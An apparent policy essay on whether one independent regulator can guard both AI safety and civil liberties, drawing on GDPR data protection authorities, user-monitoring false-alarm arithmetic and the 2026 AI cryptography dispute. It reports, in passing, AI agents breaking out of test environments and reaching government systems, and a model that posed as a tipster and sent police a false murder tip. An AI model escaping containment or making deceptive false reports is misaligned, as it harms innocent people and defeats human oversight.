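# Can one independent AI regulator guard both safety and civil liberties?

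## The question, and what a data protection authority does

Legislators in several countries are working out who should oversee artificial intelligence (AI), and much of what they want done falls into two jobs. One is to prevent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or comparable irreversible harm. The other is to protect civil liberties, the rights that limit what the state and powerful companies may do to people, such as privacy, free expression, fair procedure and equal treatment. Some proposals would give both jobs to a combined regulator, a single public body that takes no orders from ministers. The question is whether one body can do both jobs without neglecting one or compromising it to serve the other.

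An AI model that helps someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon would be a catastrophic risk. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the head of MI5, the British security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for such weapons. A US bill that the AI company Anthropic proposed in October 2026 sets a numerical threshold for catastrophe and would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

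One civil liberties concern is the use of cameras that scan and recognise the faces of everyone in a public place without their consent. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights received evidence describing this use for *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Police may stop a passer-by whom the software has wrongly matched, and that person may never learn that software was involved.

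A combined regulator is under discussion in Britain. At least 13 British regulators have some remit over AI and none deals with AI alone, Computer Weekly reported in *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (February 2026). The human rights committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for a single independent statutory body to hear people's concerns about AI, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The committee would also prohibit very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the passage, in which the committee justifies the ban by the risk to human rights, treating catastrophe as the extreme case of a rights violation. A body that enforced the whole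 of such a law would be a combined regulator. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026, but Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) shows that it had not arrived by 1 December.

Other drafters keep the two jobs separate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats a digital rights framework as one of five separate approaches, alongside a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also says the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI. Work on the most advanced systems could not resume until the department's rules were in place (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Anthropic's draft would rely on the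 Commerce Department to stop a dangerous model. In this small sample, the people most worried about catastrophe look to the government and the people most worried about rights want a regulator independent of it, so a combined regulator cannot satisfy both.

### Why data protection authorities

No regulator responsible for both AI safety and civil liberties has a long record. The closest equivalent that does is the data protection authority, a public body that is independent of government by law and enforces rules on the use of personal data. Every EU country has at least one to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

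Like the AI regulator in question, a data protection authority is independent: Article 52 of the GDPR requires its members to "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". It also protects a right, rather than only enforcing a product standard. In *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) calls the authorities the key enforcers of the fundamental right to the protection of personal data. The study draws on 70 interviews with staff of the authorities in all 27 member states and is the closest look at how they experience their work.

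The authorities oversee the state as well as companies. They supervise large EU databases for migration and border control, including the Entry/Exit System, which holds biometric data on people who come to the EU for short stays. A regulator of AI and civil liberties would also need to cover both, since a police force can misuse face recognition as easily as a shop can.

Data protection authorities have already acted against firms that build AI. Italy's authority opened an investigation of ChatGPT after press reports of a breach on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed users the titles of other people's chats. Chiara (2025) describes that case and notes that the same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Three months later, the authority fined Luka Inc., the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, and ordered it to comply with the law. The European Data Protection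 Board (EDPB), where national authorities sit together and settle their disputes, reports that decision in its notice *AI*.

### Tasks, powers and fines

Two chapters of the GDPR contain the basic scheme, and Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, reproduces both. The CNPD's *Chapter VI* covers the authorities themselves. Article 57 gives each of them 22 tasks, the last of which is a catch-all for anything else related to personal data. At the centre are enforcement, complaints and investigations. Around these sits a good deal of other work:

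- advising parliament and government on draft laws
- explaining the rules to the public, with special attention to children, and to the organisations that must follow them
- keeping track of new technology and commercial practice
- helping authorities in other countries
- approving contract clauses, codes of conduct and certification criteria

The service is free for the individual. An authority may refuse a request, or charge for it, only if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. It therefore has little control over how many complaints it must handle. When staff run short, it can most easily drop own-initiative investigations, which it chooses to open without a complaint.

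Article 58 gives data protection authorities three groups of powers. The investigative powers let an authority order an organisation to hand over any information it needs, carry out audits, and obtain access to premises and equipment. The corrective powers let it reprimand an organisation, order changes to how the organisation uses data, order erasure, suspend transfers of data abroad, or ban a use of data temporarily or permanently. It can also warn an organisation that a planned use is likely to break the law, which lets the authority act before harm has happened. The third group covers authorisations and advice, so the same body advises, investigates and punishes the same organisations.

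Fines have their own rules, in the CNPD's *Chapter VIII*. There are two ceilings:

| Kind of breach | Highest possible fine |
| --- | --- |
| Organisational duties, such as impact assessments and data protection by design | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Basic principles, consent, individuals' rights, transfers abroad, disobeying an authority's order | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

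In both rows, the percentage sets the ceiling once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the ceilings are €2 billion and €4 billion. Within these limits, the authority must fit each fine to the case by weighing the damage, the number of people affected, intent or negligence, earlier breaches, how far the company cooperated and several other factors. If a company breaks several provisions in the same or linked operations, the total fine may not exceed the limit for the most serious breach.

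The scheme is weaker against the state. Each country decides whether and to what extent its authority may fine public bodies, so an authority may be able to ban a ministry from using a database but not to fine the ministry for using it. An authority has no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, and its own decisions can be challenged in court.

Some of this may change. In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which determines how far the authorities' remit extends. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

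### One complaint, from filing to fine

In 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained to Norway's data protection authority about the advertising technology company AppNexus, later renamed Xandr and now part of Microsoft. Under the GDPR, which Norway applies although it is outside the EU, anyone who believes an organisation has misused their data has the right to complain, and non-profit bodies can complain on people's behalf. Complaints by non-profits matter in online advertising because few people could name the companies that trade in their data.

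An authority that receives a complaint first has to determine which country's authority should handle it. If the company has its main EU establishment in another country, that country's authority normally leads, under a procedure known as the one-stop-shop. Here the Norwegian authority handled the matter as a national case. It then had to investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant about progress and outcome within a reasonable period. The person whose data is at issue can go to court if three months pass without news, but these articles set no deadline for the decision itself.

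The decision came on 2 October 2026, about six years after the complaint. The authority fined Xandr €8.6 million, according to Europrivacy's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*. The fine was based on Article 6, which requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and Article 9, which protects especially sensitive data. Violations of either article fall in the higher tier of fines, where the maximum is at least €20 million, so Xandr's fine was less than half the maximum. A company fined this way can still challenge the decision in court.

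The Norwegian complaint took six years, but one case doesn't show how long complaints usually take. Italy's authority took about nineteen months from the ChatGPT breach to its decision in November 2024, in an investigation it opened itself. Still, the company in the Norwegian complaint changed its name before the case ended, and an AI regulator would supervise products that change much faster than advertising exchanges do.

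### Four points, and independence beneath them

The data protection authorities' experience with four issues is relevant to a combined regulator. The first is resources, because a body that must answer every complaint may have none left for dangers nobody complains about. The second is enforcement across borders, because the largest companies operate everywhere and have their European headquarters in a few countries. The third is conflicting duties. Article 51 already gives the authorities two aims, to protect people's rights and to help personal data flow freely within the EU, and how they have handled such tensions is some guide to how a combined regulator would handle worse ones. The fourth is resistance from companies with large legal budgets and from governments that dislike supervision.

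All four depend on the authority's independence. The state funds the authority and is also among the bodies it supervises. A few officials told FRA they saw a danger where a ministry that runs large databases of personal data must also approve the authority's budget. Such control over the budget can undermine the authority's independence even if nobody gives it instructions.

### Where the comparison is weak

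Data protection authorities mostly act on harm that is frequent, visible and reversible, while catastrophic risk is none of these. Their record is therefore much better evidence about how a combined regulator would protect civil liberties than about how it would handle safety. On safety, the record can show how such a body is funded and withstands a lawsuit, but not whether it would notice a dangerous model in time.

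Frequency matters because authorities use complaints to decide where to look. No one complains beforehand about a model that could help to build a weapon, so the safety half of the regulator's work would depend almost entirely on inquiries it opens itself. Some officials told FRA that their authorities lacked the resources for such inquiries.

ChatGPT's users could see the 2023 bug on their own screens, but the developer's staff may be the only people who know about a dangerous capability. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by voluntary agreement, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this does not guarantee access before release. Powers to demand information and enter premises, like those in Article 58, would help a regulator find such capabilities. Plenty of discrimination by software is hidden too, and the Joint Committee on Human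 Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

The hardest difference to get around is that the harms a data protection authority handles are easier to reverse than some harms from AI. An authority can order a company to erase data or stop using it, and most victims of a leak can recover even though nobody can fully undo it. But no regulator can retrieve an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, after thousands of people have copied it. A fine of 4% of turnover deters only a company that expects to be around to pay it, and it can't help people who have already been killed.

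The authorities also work from a written list of duties, whereas the experts a safety regulator would consult still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, as Rough (2026) explains to British members of parliament in *AI safety*. An undated California State Assembly paper contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decisions with frontier risks, which it called speculative and remote but potentially catastrophic. Frontier risks now seem less remote. By November 2026 the British business committee had reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A regulator can count and investigate such incidents, which brings the safety job a little closer to the work data protection authorities already do.

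Data protection authorities have little experience of approving systems before release, which both the human rights committee and the Sanders–Casar bill would require for the riskiest systems. The GDPR largely replaced an older system of authorisations with one in which organisations assess their own risks and must consult the authority only when the risk is high. According to FRA, authorities receive very few of these consultation requests. The officials it interviewed attributed this to organisations not fully understanding the risks they are running, especially when they develop AI.

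## What a combined AI regulator would do, and where its two duties conflict

A combined regulator's six most important powers would be inspecting models and documents, collecting incident reports, making companies monitor their users for misuse, checking the identity of anyone who buys large amounts of computing power, restricting the publication of dangerous findings, and ordering a company to halt a model. Some of its powers would be familiar to a data protection authority, and others would be new. Its duties to protect safety and rights would mostly require the same action when a power affects only companies, but would conflict most when it affects individuals, especially users and researchers.

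### Inspecting models and documents

A safety inspector needs to test before a model's release whether it will escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon, and to read the company's own test results. A rights inspector needs the training data, the error rates for different groups of people and records of the system's decisions. A single legal power of access, similar to the one in Article 58 of the GDPR, would serve both. The two inspectors could also help each other, since a company that hides bad results about one kind of harm may well hide them about the other.

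The regulator's two duties first conflict over the records its inspectors collect. To learn how people misuse a chatbot, safety staff would want to read real conversations, most of them from people who have done nothing wrong and may have been asking about an illness or a divorce. To protect these people, the regulator would have to take only the records an inquiry needs, delete them afterwards and keep them from the police unless a court agrees.

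Staffing makes the two duties harder to combine. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, is the only US federal agency with the skills and people to test the top models by attacking them. A new regulator might well borrow staff from an agency like that, and it would then struggle to convince users that these inspectors weren't sharing what they read with their home agency.

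### Collecting incident reports

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company had set it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to an Associated Press story published in Fortune as *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One of the pages was on a site where the public can submit information about killings, and the model posed as someone who might know about the case. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

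Both duties give a regulator reason to want that report soon. On safety, the incident was a small case of a system affecting the outside world in a way nobody intended, and a regulator that hears of many small cases may be able to anticipate a larger one. On civil liberties, a made-up tip could send detectives to an innocent person's home. Under the GDPR, a company must normally tell the authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it. Australia's proposed national rules could create a similar duty for "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026).

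The disagreement is over who else should see the report. People harmed by an incident need to know about it before they can complain, but a full account of how a model got out of a test environment could help others repeat it. A regulator can usually solve this by telling the people affected and publishing a summary. A harder problem is that a company may not want to admit an incident to a body that can fine it, which harms both safety and rights.

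### Monitoring users for misuse

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had banned the killer's account about eight months earlier, after its misuse scans flagged it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed the posts (Van Dort, *Closing the Reporting Gap*, 2026) but did not tell the police.

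O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had not referred the killer's account to the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". In the months before the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account. The killer also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the killer's name.

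Eight deaths are far fewer than the 50 at which Anthropic's draft bill would apply, but a company looking for someone who wants to build a biological weapon would scan conversations in much the same way. The company should scan everyone for safety, because dangerous users do not identify themselves, but to respect rights it should leave private conversations alone unless it has some reason to suspect the person. It cannot do both, and the damage depends on how often the scan is wrong.

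An illustrative example shows how much. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and that 1 in 10 million of them is dangerous, which makes 120 people. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. All of these numbers are assumptions. One scan of all users then gives:

- dangerous people flagged: 120 × 0.99 ≈ 119
- innocent people flagged: (1,200,000,000 − 120) × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000
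- chance that a flagged person is dangerous: 119 ÷ 1,200,119, or about 1 in 10,000

The detector is right about 99.9% of users, yet almost everyone it flags is innocent because innocent users far outnumber dangerous ones. Catching more of the dangerous users barely helps, since a detector that caught all of them would find only one more person and flag just as many innocent ones. The false-alarm rate, the share of innocent people whom the detector flags, matters much more.

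If human reviewers then correctly clear 99% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 10% of the dangerous ones, about 107 of the original 120 remain.

| False-alarm rate of the detector | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per dangerous person flagged | Innocent people left after the human check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12 million | about 101,000 | 120,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | about 10,100 | 12,000 |
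| 0.01% | 120,000 | about 1,010 | 1,200 |
| 0.001% | 12,000 | about 101 | 120 |

With the original detector, the company would still report about 112 innocent people for every dangerous one. The two groups are about equal only in the bottom row, where the detector is a hundred times better than the original.

The human check also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. At five minutes a case, 1.2 million cases would take 100,000 hours, a week's work for 2,500 people. Strangers would also read the conversations of 1.2 million people who had done nothing wrong. The check protects innocent users from a police visit, but it doesn't protect their privacy and may reduce it.

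The calculation probably overestimates the reviewers, since it assumes that they can clear innocent people whom the software could not, even though both see the same text. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm, and that a low threshold could wrongly flag a novelist working out a murder plot. The article also appeared as Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). People also struggle to tell which conversations are likely to lead to harm. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over apparent threats against its chief executive. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him.

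Nobody knows the true share of dangerous users either. If it were 1 in a million, the original detector would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous one, which is a better ratio but still a bad one.

A regulator could reduce the conflict by narrowing what companies look for. Many harmless people talk about violence, but few ask for detailed help with making a pathogen spread more easily, so scanning for such requests should raise fewer false alarms, though it would still flag some virologists. That makes monitoring easier to defend for catastrophic risk than for ordinary crime. A general duty to act responsibly does not settle what companies should look for or how many false alarms are acceptable. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would impose such a duty on chatbot companies, and one safety advocate told Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first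 step' on regulation*, that its effect depends heavily on the details.

### Identity checks on buyers of computing power

Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, which many developers rent from cloud companies. If those companies had to check who their largest customers were, much as banks check who is opening an account, the regulator would know who could build a dangerous model. It could then focus its inspections on those customers.

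The rights at risk are privacy and equal treatment. A register of customers can leak, and a cloud company that fears a penalty may turn customers away because of their nationality. But while the threshold stays high, few individuals come near it. The customers checked are mostly companies, and the check identifies them without anyone reading what they write. Limiting how long the cloud company keeps the records and letting refused customers appeal would deal with most of the remaining risk.

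As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a regulator that wants to keep covering that capability has to lower the threshold. If the computing power needed halved every year, the threshold would fall to about 3% of its starting level in five years. A rule written for a handful of companies might then require university groups and hobbyists to identify themselves. A legislature could keep this from happening unnoticed by requiring a new vote for each reduction.

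### Restricting dangerous findings: the cryptography dispute

Encryption keeps messages, payments and medical records private, and much of it depends on mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard to solve quickly. By 2026 AI models had become good at finding shortcuts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could not be better, because the world was choosing new algorithms and public attacks would show which ones to trust.

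The labs did not publish their later discoveries, which did affect cryptography in use. VandeHei reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and to a lesser extent Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had done so at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei thought it unclear whether all three had paused. Any pause was also limited, since Anthropic published other cryptographic research on 30 November.

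The government went public on 2 December with somewhat confusing statements. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes both.

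Three days later the two labs said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not name any algorithm or mention a pause.

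The NSA is considering going further, according to Reuters' sources, with security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for itself at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Someone who worked out an attack before banks, hospitals and governments had changed their encryption might be able to read or forge private traffic. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and develop an attack sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems to safer standards in the first half of 2027, so even a few months of secrecy could help.

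Several freedoms were also at stake. Researchers want to investigate and publish their findings, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. Users have an interest in knowing which algorithm is weak so that they can choose a safer product. Their privacy is a reason for both secrecy, which protects it from criminals today, and open research, which improves encryption. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could exploit a weakness that it saw before anybody else. That is a good reason to give such decisions to an independent body.

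Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, distinguishes between restricting disclosure and slowing research, which the reported pause treated together. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she accepts that labs should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried in public to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government, calling code-breaking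 research a "huge national security issue" and saying it was right to decide who sees what.

The main question is whether a restriction slows attackers more than defenders. One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures held for cryptography, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead. Goldwasser therefore has the stronger argument on research, because a lab that stops its research cannot warn anyone about what it would have found, while its rivals carry on. Her case for openness is weaker on publication, and she does not press it there. A regulator could act compatibly with both duties by leaving research alone and delaying publication of a dangerous method for a fixed period, with reasons and a right of appeal.

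### Ordering a model halted

The power to order a model stopped is the bluntest of the six, and advocates of both safety and civil liberties want the regulator to have it. Italy's data protection authority used such an order to protect personal data when it blocked DeepSeek. A safety regulator would use one against a model that had started attacking other computers, or that testing showed could design a weapon.

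The two duties conflict over procedure. For safety, the order has to take effect within hours. Fair procedure means giving the company reasons, a chance to reply and access to a court, and the people who rely on the model also have interests. An interim order can satisfy both duties if it takes effect at once and lapses unless a court confirms it within, say, two weeks. The conflict is also milder before release, when nobody outside the company depends on the model yet.

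Secrecy makes it worse. According to VandeHei, the US administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without saying so publicly. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government has handled the encryption problem well. All of those models may have been dangerous, but if officials stopped one because they disliked the company or the model's political answers, nobody outside could tell. A regulator with a duty to protect free expression could not defend such a halt, even if it was right about the danger.

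### One duty or two?

Some people would say that these are disagreements within a single duty, because protecting life is a human rights obligation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reasons this way when it justifies banning the most dangerous systems by citing the risk to rights. European law supports the idea. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can violate the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps. It added that the police must respect due process and privacy when they take those steps. On this view, a combined regulator would weigh one right against another with all the facts in front of it, as human rights courts already do, whereas two separate regulators would each see only part of the problem.

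The opposing view is that safety powers are surveillance powers, whatever their purpose, and that whoever uses them needs an outside check. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", although she found the worry about mass killings hard to dismiss. On this view, even staff who care about rights need an outside check, because they get into trouble for some mistakes and not others.

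After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting, and the government of British Columbia and victims' families sued the company. OpenAI apologised, promised to keep strengthening its procedure for referring users to the police, and agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces. All of this pressure was to report more people. A user whom the software wrongly flags may never find out, and even one who does has a less compelling case to put to a minister than a bereaved family. A regulator in charge of monitoring would face the same pressure, and would gradually accept more false alarms without anyone deciding that it should.

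That argument holds even if the first view is correct. Suppose that life and privacy are both rights and that the regulator owes people one duty covering both. It still has to decide how many innocent people's conversations a company may read to find one killer, and calling both interests rights doesn't settle that number. The first view does show that each job requires facts from the other, so a rights body that never saw the evidence of danger would make poor decisions too. The outside check could be a court that approves the rules for scanning, or an auditor who publishes the number of innocent people flagged, as long as neither answers to the officials who run the monitoring.

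## How independence is guaranteed and how it is weakened

An outside check on surveillance only works if the people who run it can displease the government and the companies they oversee without fear of retaliation. Three articles of the GDPR and a series of court rulings protect Europe's data protection authorities. These protections work well when a minister tries to give an authority orders, but much less well when a government appoints someone who suits its interests. American regulators have had little comparable protection since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026.

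### What the GDPR fixes and what it leaves open

Articles 52 to 54 settle some points for every country and leave others to national law.

| Part of the guarantee | What the GDPR fixes | What each country decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Members take none from anybody | Nothing |
| Appointment | A transparent procedure and a qualified candidate | Whether parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints |
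| Term | At least four years | The exact length, and whether members can serve again |
| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct, or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the job | The procedure |
| Staff | The authority chooses and directs its own | How many it can afford |
| Budget | Separate, public and sufficient for its tasks | The amount |
| Other jobs | No incompatible job during the term | Which jobs members may take afterwards |

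GDPR.eu's *Art. 52 GDPR Independence* bans instructions to members and also requires them to stay free from external influence, "whether direct or indirect", which covers unspoken pressure. The staffing rule deals with one source of that pressure. If a ministry lent its officials to the authority, they would know that the ministry decided their next promotion.

The dismissal rule in DPO Centre's *Article 53* prevents a government from sacking a commissioner for an unwelcome decision. FRA points out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the authorities' independence. The EU's legislators therefore could not abolish that independence simply by amending the GDPR.

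The right-hand column shows how a government keeps its influence. The government may appoint the members itself, and the authority's budget may be part of the national budget, according to the text that the CNPD reproduces. A commissioner who hopes for a second term may also need the approval of ministers whose departments the authority supervises.

### Three rulings against governments

The requirement of "complete independence" predates the GDPR. It comes from a 1995 directive, and the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted it in three cases that the European Commission brought against member states.

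*Commission v Germany* (2010) concerned German federal states that let government officials review the decisions of the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany argued that the review only ensured that the authorities obeyed the law. The court ruled against it, partly because a government can have its own interest in a case. It might want a company's data for tax or police work, or want to protect a large local employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions and now also their AI supervisor, welcomed the judgment and explained that an authority therefore must not be part of government (EDPS, 2010).

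The court's other reason was what it called "prior compliance". Officials who know that a superior can review their decisions may start deciding as the superior would like without being asked. The authorities must "remain above any suspicion of partiality" (wording from the legal database Lexploria). The risk of political pressure changing decisions was enough, so the Commission did not have to show that this had happened.

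Austrian law already forbade anyone to give the country's authority instructions. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the court held that this was necessary but not enough. The Federal Chancellery employed and supervised the official who managed the authority's daily business. It also supplied the staff, and the Chancellor could demand information about any part of the authority's work at any time. The court accepted that the authority could be funded through a ministry's budget, provided this did not stop it from acting independently.

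András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term, but Hungary ended it early when it replaced his office with a new authority in January 2012. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the court accepted that a country may redesign its authority but said that it must let the sitting commissioner finish the term. Otherwise, every commissioner would work under the threat of removal through a convenient reorganisation. The judgment came 27 months after Jóri lost his post, when less than half a year of his original term remained. Such a ruling declares that the state broke the law but does not reinstate the commissioner.

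If an EU government housed a combined regulator in a ministry or lent it a ministry's staff, it could expect the same objections, at least for the regulator's data protection work. But all three cases dealt with pressure from the state, not with a commissioner's earlier career in a company that the authority regulates.

### Niamh Sweeney's appointment in Ireland

Meta, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) runs the main cases against them on behalf of people across the EU. Three commissioners head the DPC. The government announced the selection of the third, Niamh Sweeney, on 17 September 2025, according to the DPC's *DPC Welcomes the Appointment of 3rd Commissioner* (2025). Her five-year term began on 13 October.

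Sweeney was a journalist and a ministerial adviser before spending six years at Meta. She was Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and then WhatsApp's director of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to The Irish Times' *ICCL submits complaint to European Commission over appointment of Niamh Sweeney*. She later worked for the payments company Stripe and for a communications firm in London. According to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*, the DPC has fined Meta well over €1 billion in total, and the two have fought in court for much of the past 15 years.

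The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, complained to the European Commission in October 2025, mainly about how Ireland had chosen Sweeney. The ICCL said that the only member of the five-person selection panel with data protection expertise was a lawyer who acts for large technology companies (Smalley, in *Former Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data commission ‘conflict of interest’*). PYMNTS (2025), summarising a report by Politico, called his role pivotal. The ICCL also said that Sweeney appeared to have "no technical, legal, or investigative expertise". If so, this matters legally because Article 53 requires members to have the skills for the job. The complaint relies on Articles 52 and 53 and on Article 8 of the Charter, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment*.

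The digital rights network EDRi and 40 other organisations also asked the Commission to act. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) dates the end of Sweeney's work for Meta to August 2024, which would be about a year before her appointment. Her LinkedIn profile, which Smalley checked, lists the end year as 2021.

The Commission replied that it was "not empowered to take action with respect to those appointments", which were a matter for the member states (RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*). Johnny Ryan, who brought the complaint for the ICCL, responded that the Commission had taken action against Belgium for similar behaviour.

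The Commission is right that it cannot veto a national appointment. But it can sue a country for breaking EU law, as it did in all three cases above, and the Hungarian case was about a single commissioner. It could have asked the court whether Ireland's procedure met the GDPR's requirements. It might well have lost, because the Belgian case, which it opened in 2021, concerned members with links to the government while they were in office, whereas Sweeney had left Meta four years before she joined the DPC. Because the ICCL misread a letter about a different complaint, it seemed for a few days that autumn that the Commission had changed its mind and asked Ireland for more information (RTÉ's *ICCL accepts error over letter from European Commission*).

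The Irish Department of Justice said it was "fully satisfied" with the process, since the state's Public Appointments Service had held an open competition and recommended Sweeney. In *Ireland’s data protection chief says ‘we can’t be doing enough’* (Davies, 2025), Des Hogan, who chairs the DPC, said he saw no conflict of interest because Sweeney had also held other roles and the application process was independent. He said she would stay out of any decision about Meta or Stripe.

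Sweeney's 2026 description of that arrangement is harder to interpret. She said she would stay out of decisions on the two companies, and out of related matters dating from her years of working for them. *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026) says she worked for Meta from 2015 to 2021 and for Stripe from 2021 to 2022. If the time limit applies only to the related matters, she takes no part in any Meta case, but if it applies to everything, she could help decide whether Meta may train its current AI models on Europeans' posts. The DPC could remove the doubt by publishing the exact terms.

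The best argument from Niamh Sweeney's defenders is that a regulator needs people who know how these companies work. Some inside the DPC reportedly agree, and a former colleague makes the case in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset*. But she has promised to stand aside from the Meta cases, where her knowledge would be most useful. That weakens the argument and leaves two commissioners to handle the DPC's most persistent opponent in court.

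Nobody has shown that Sweeney favours Meta, and the complaint came too early to cite any of her decisions. The court's standard does not require proof of bias, and a reasonable person could be suspicious of a regulator that a company's former lobbyist helps to run. But the court set that standard for governments that supervise their regulators, and the GDPR's rule on incompatible jobs covers only jobs held during the term of office. Until a court rules on a case like this, a government can probably lawfully appoint a former lobbyist if it runs a transparent competition.

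An AI regulator would face this problem more often. Many of the people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for one of a few laboratories, and a regulator that refused to hire them might be unable to do its safety work. Former employees are also not always friendly to their old companies. Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive who will be Ireland's next online safety commissioner, settled a High Court action against Twitter in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026). A sensible rule would let the regulator hire such people but bar them from their former employer's cases for a fixed number of years.

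### Helen Dixon's move to a law firm

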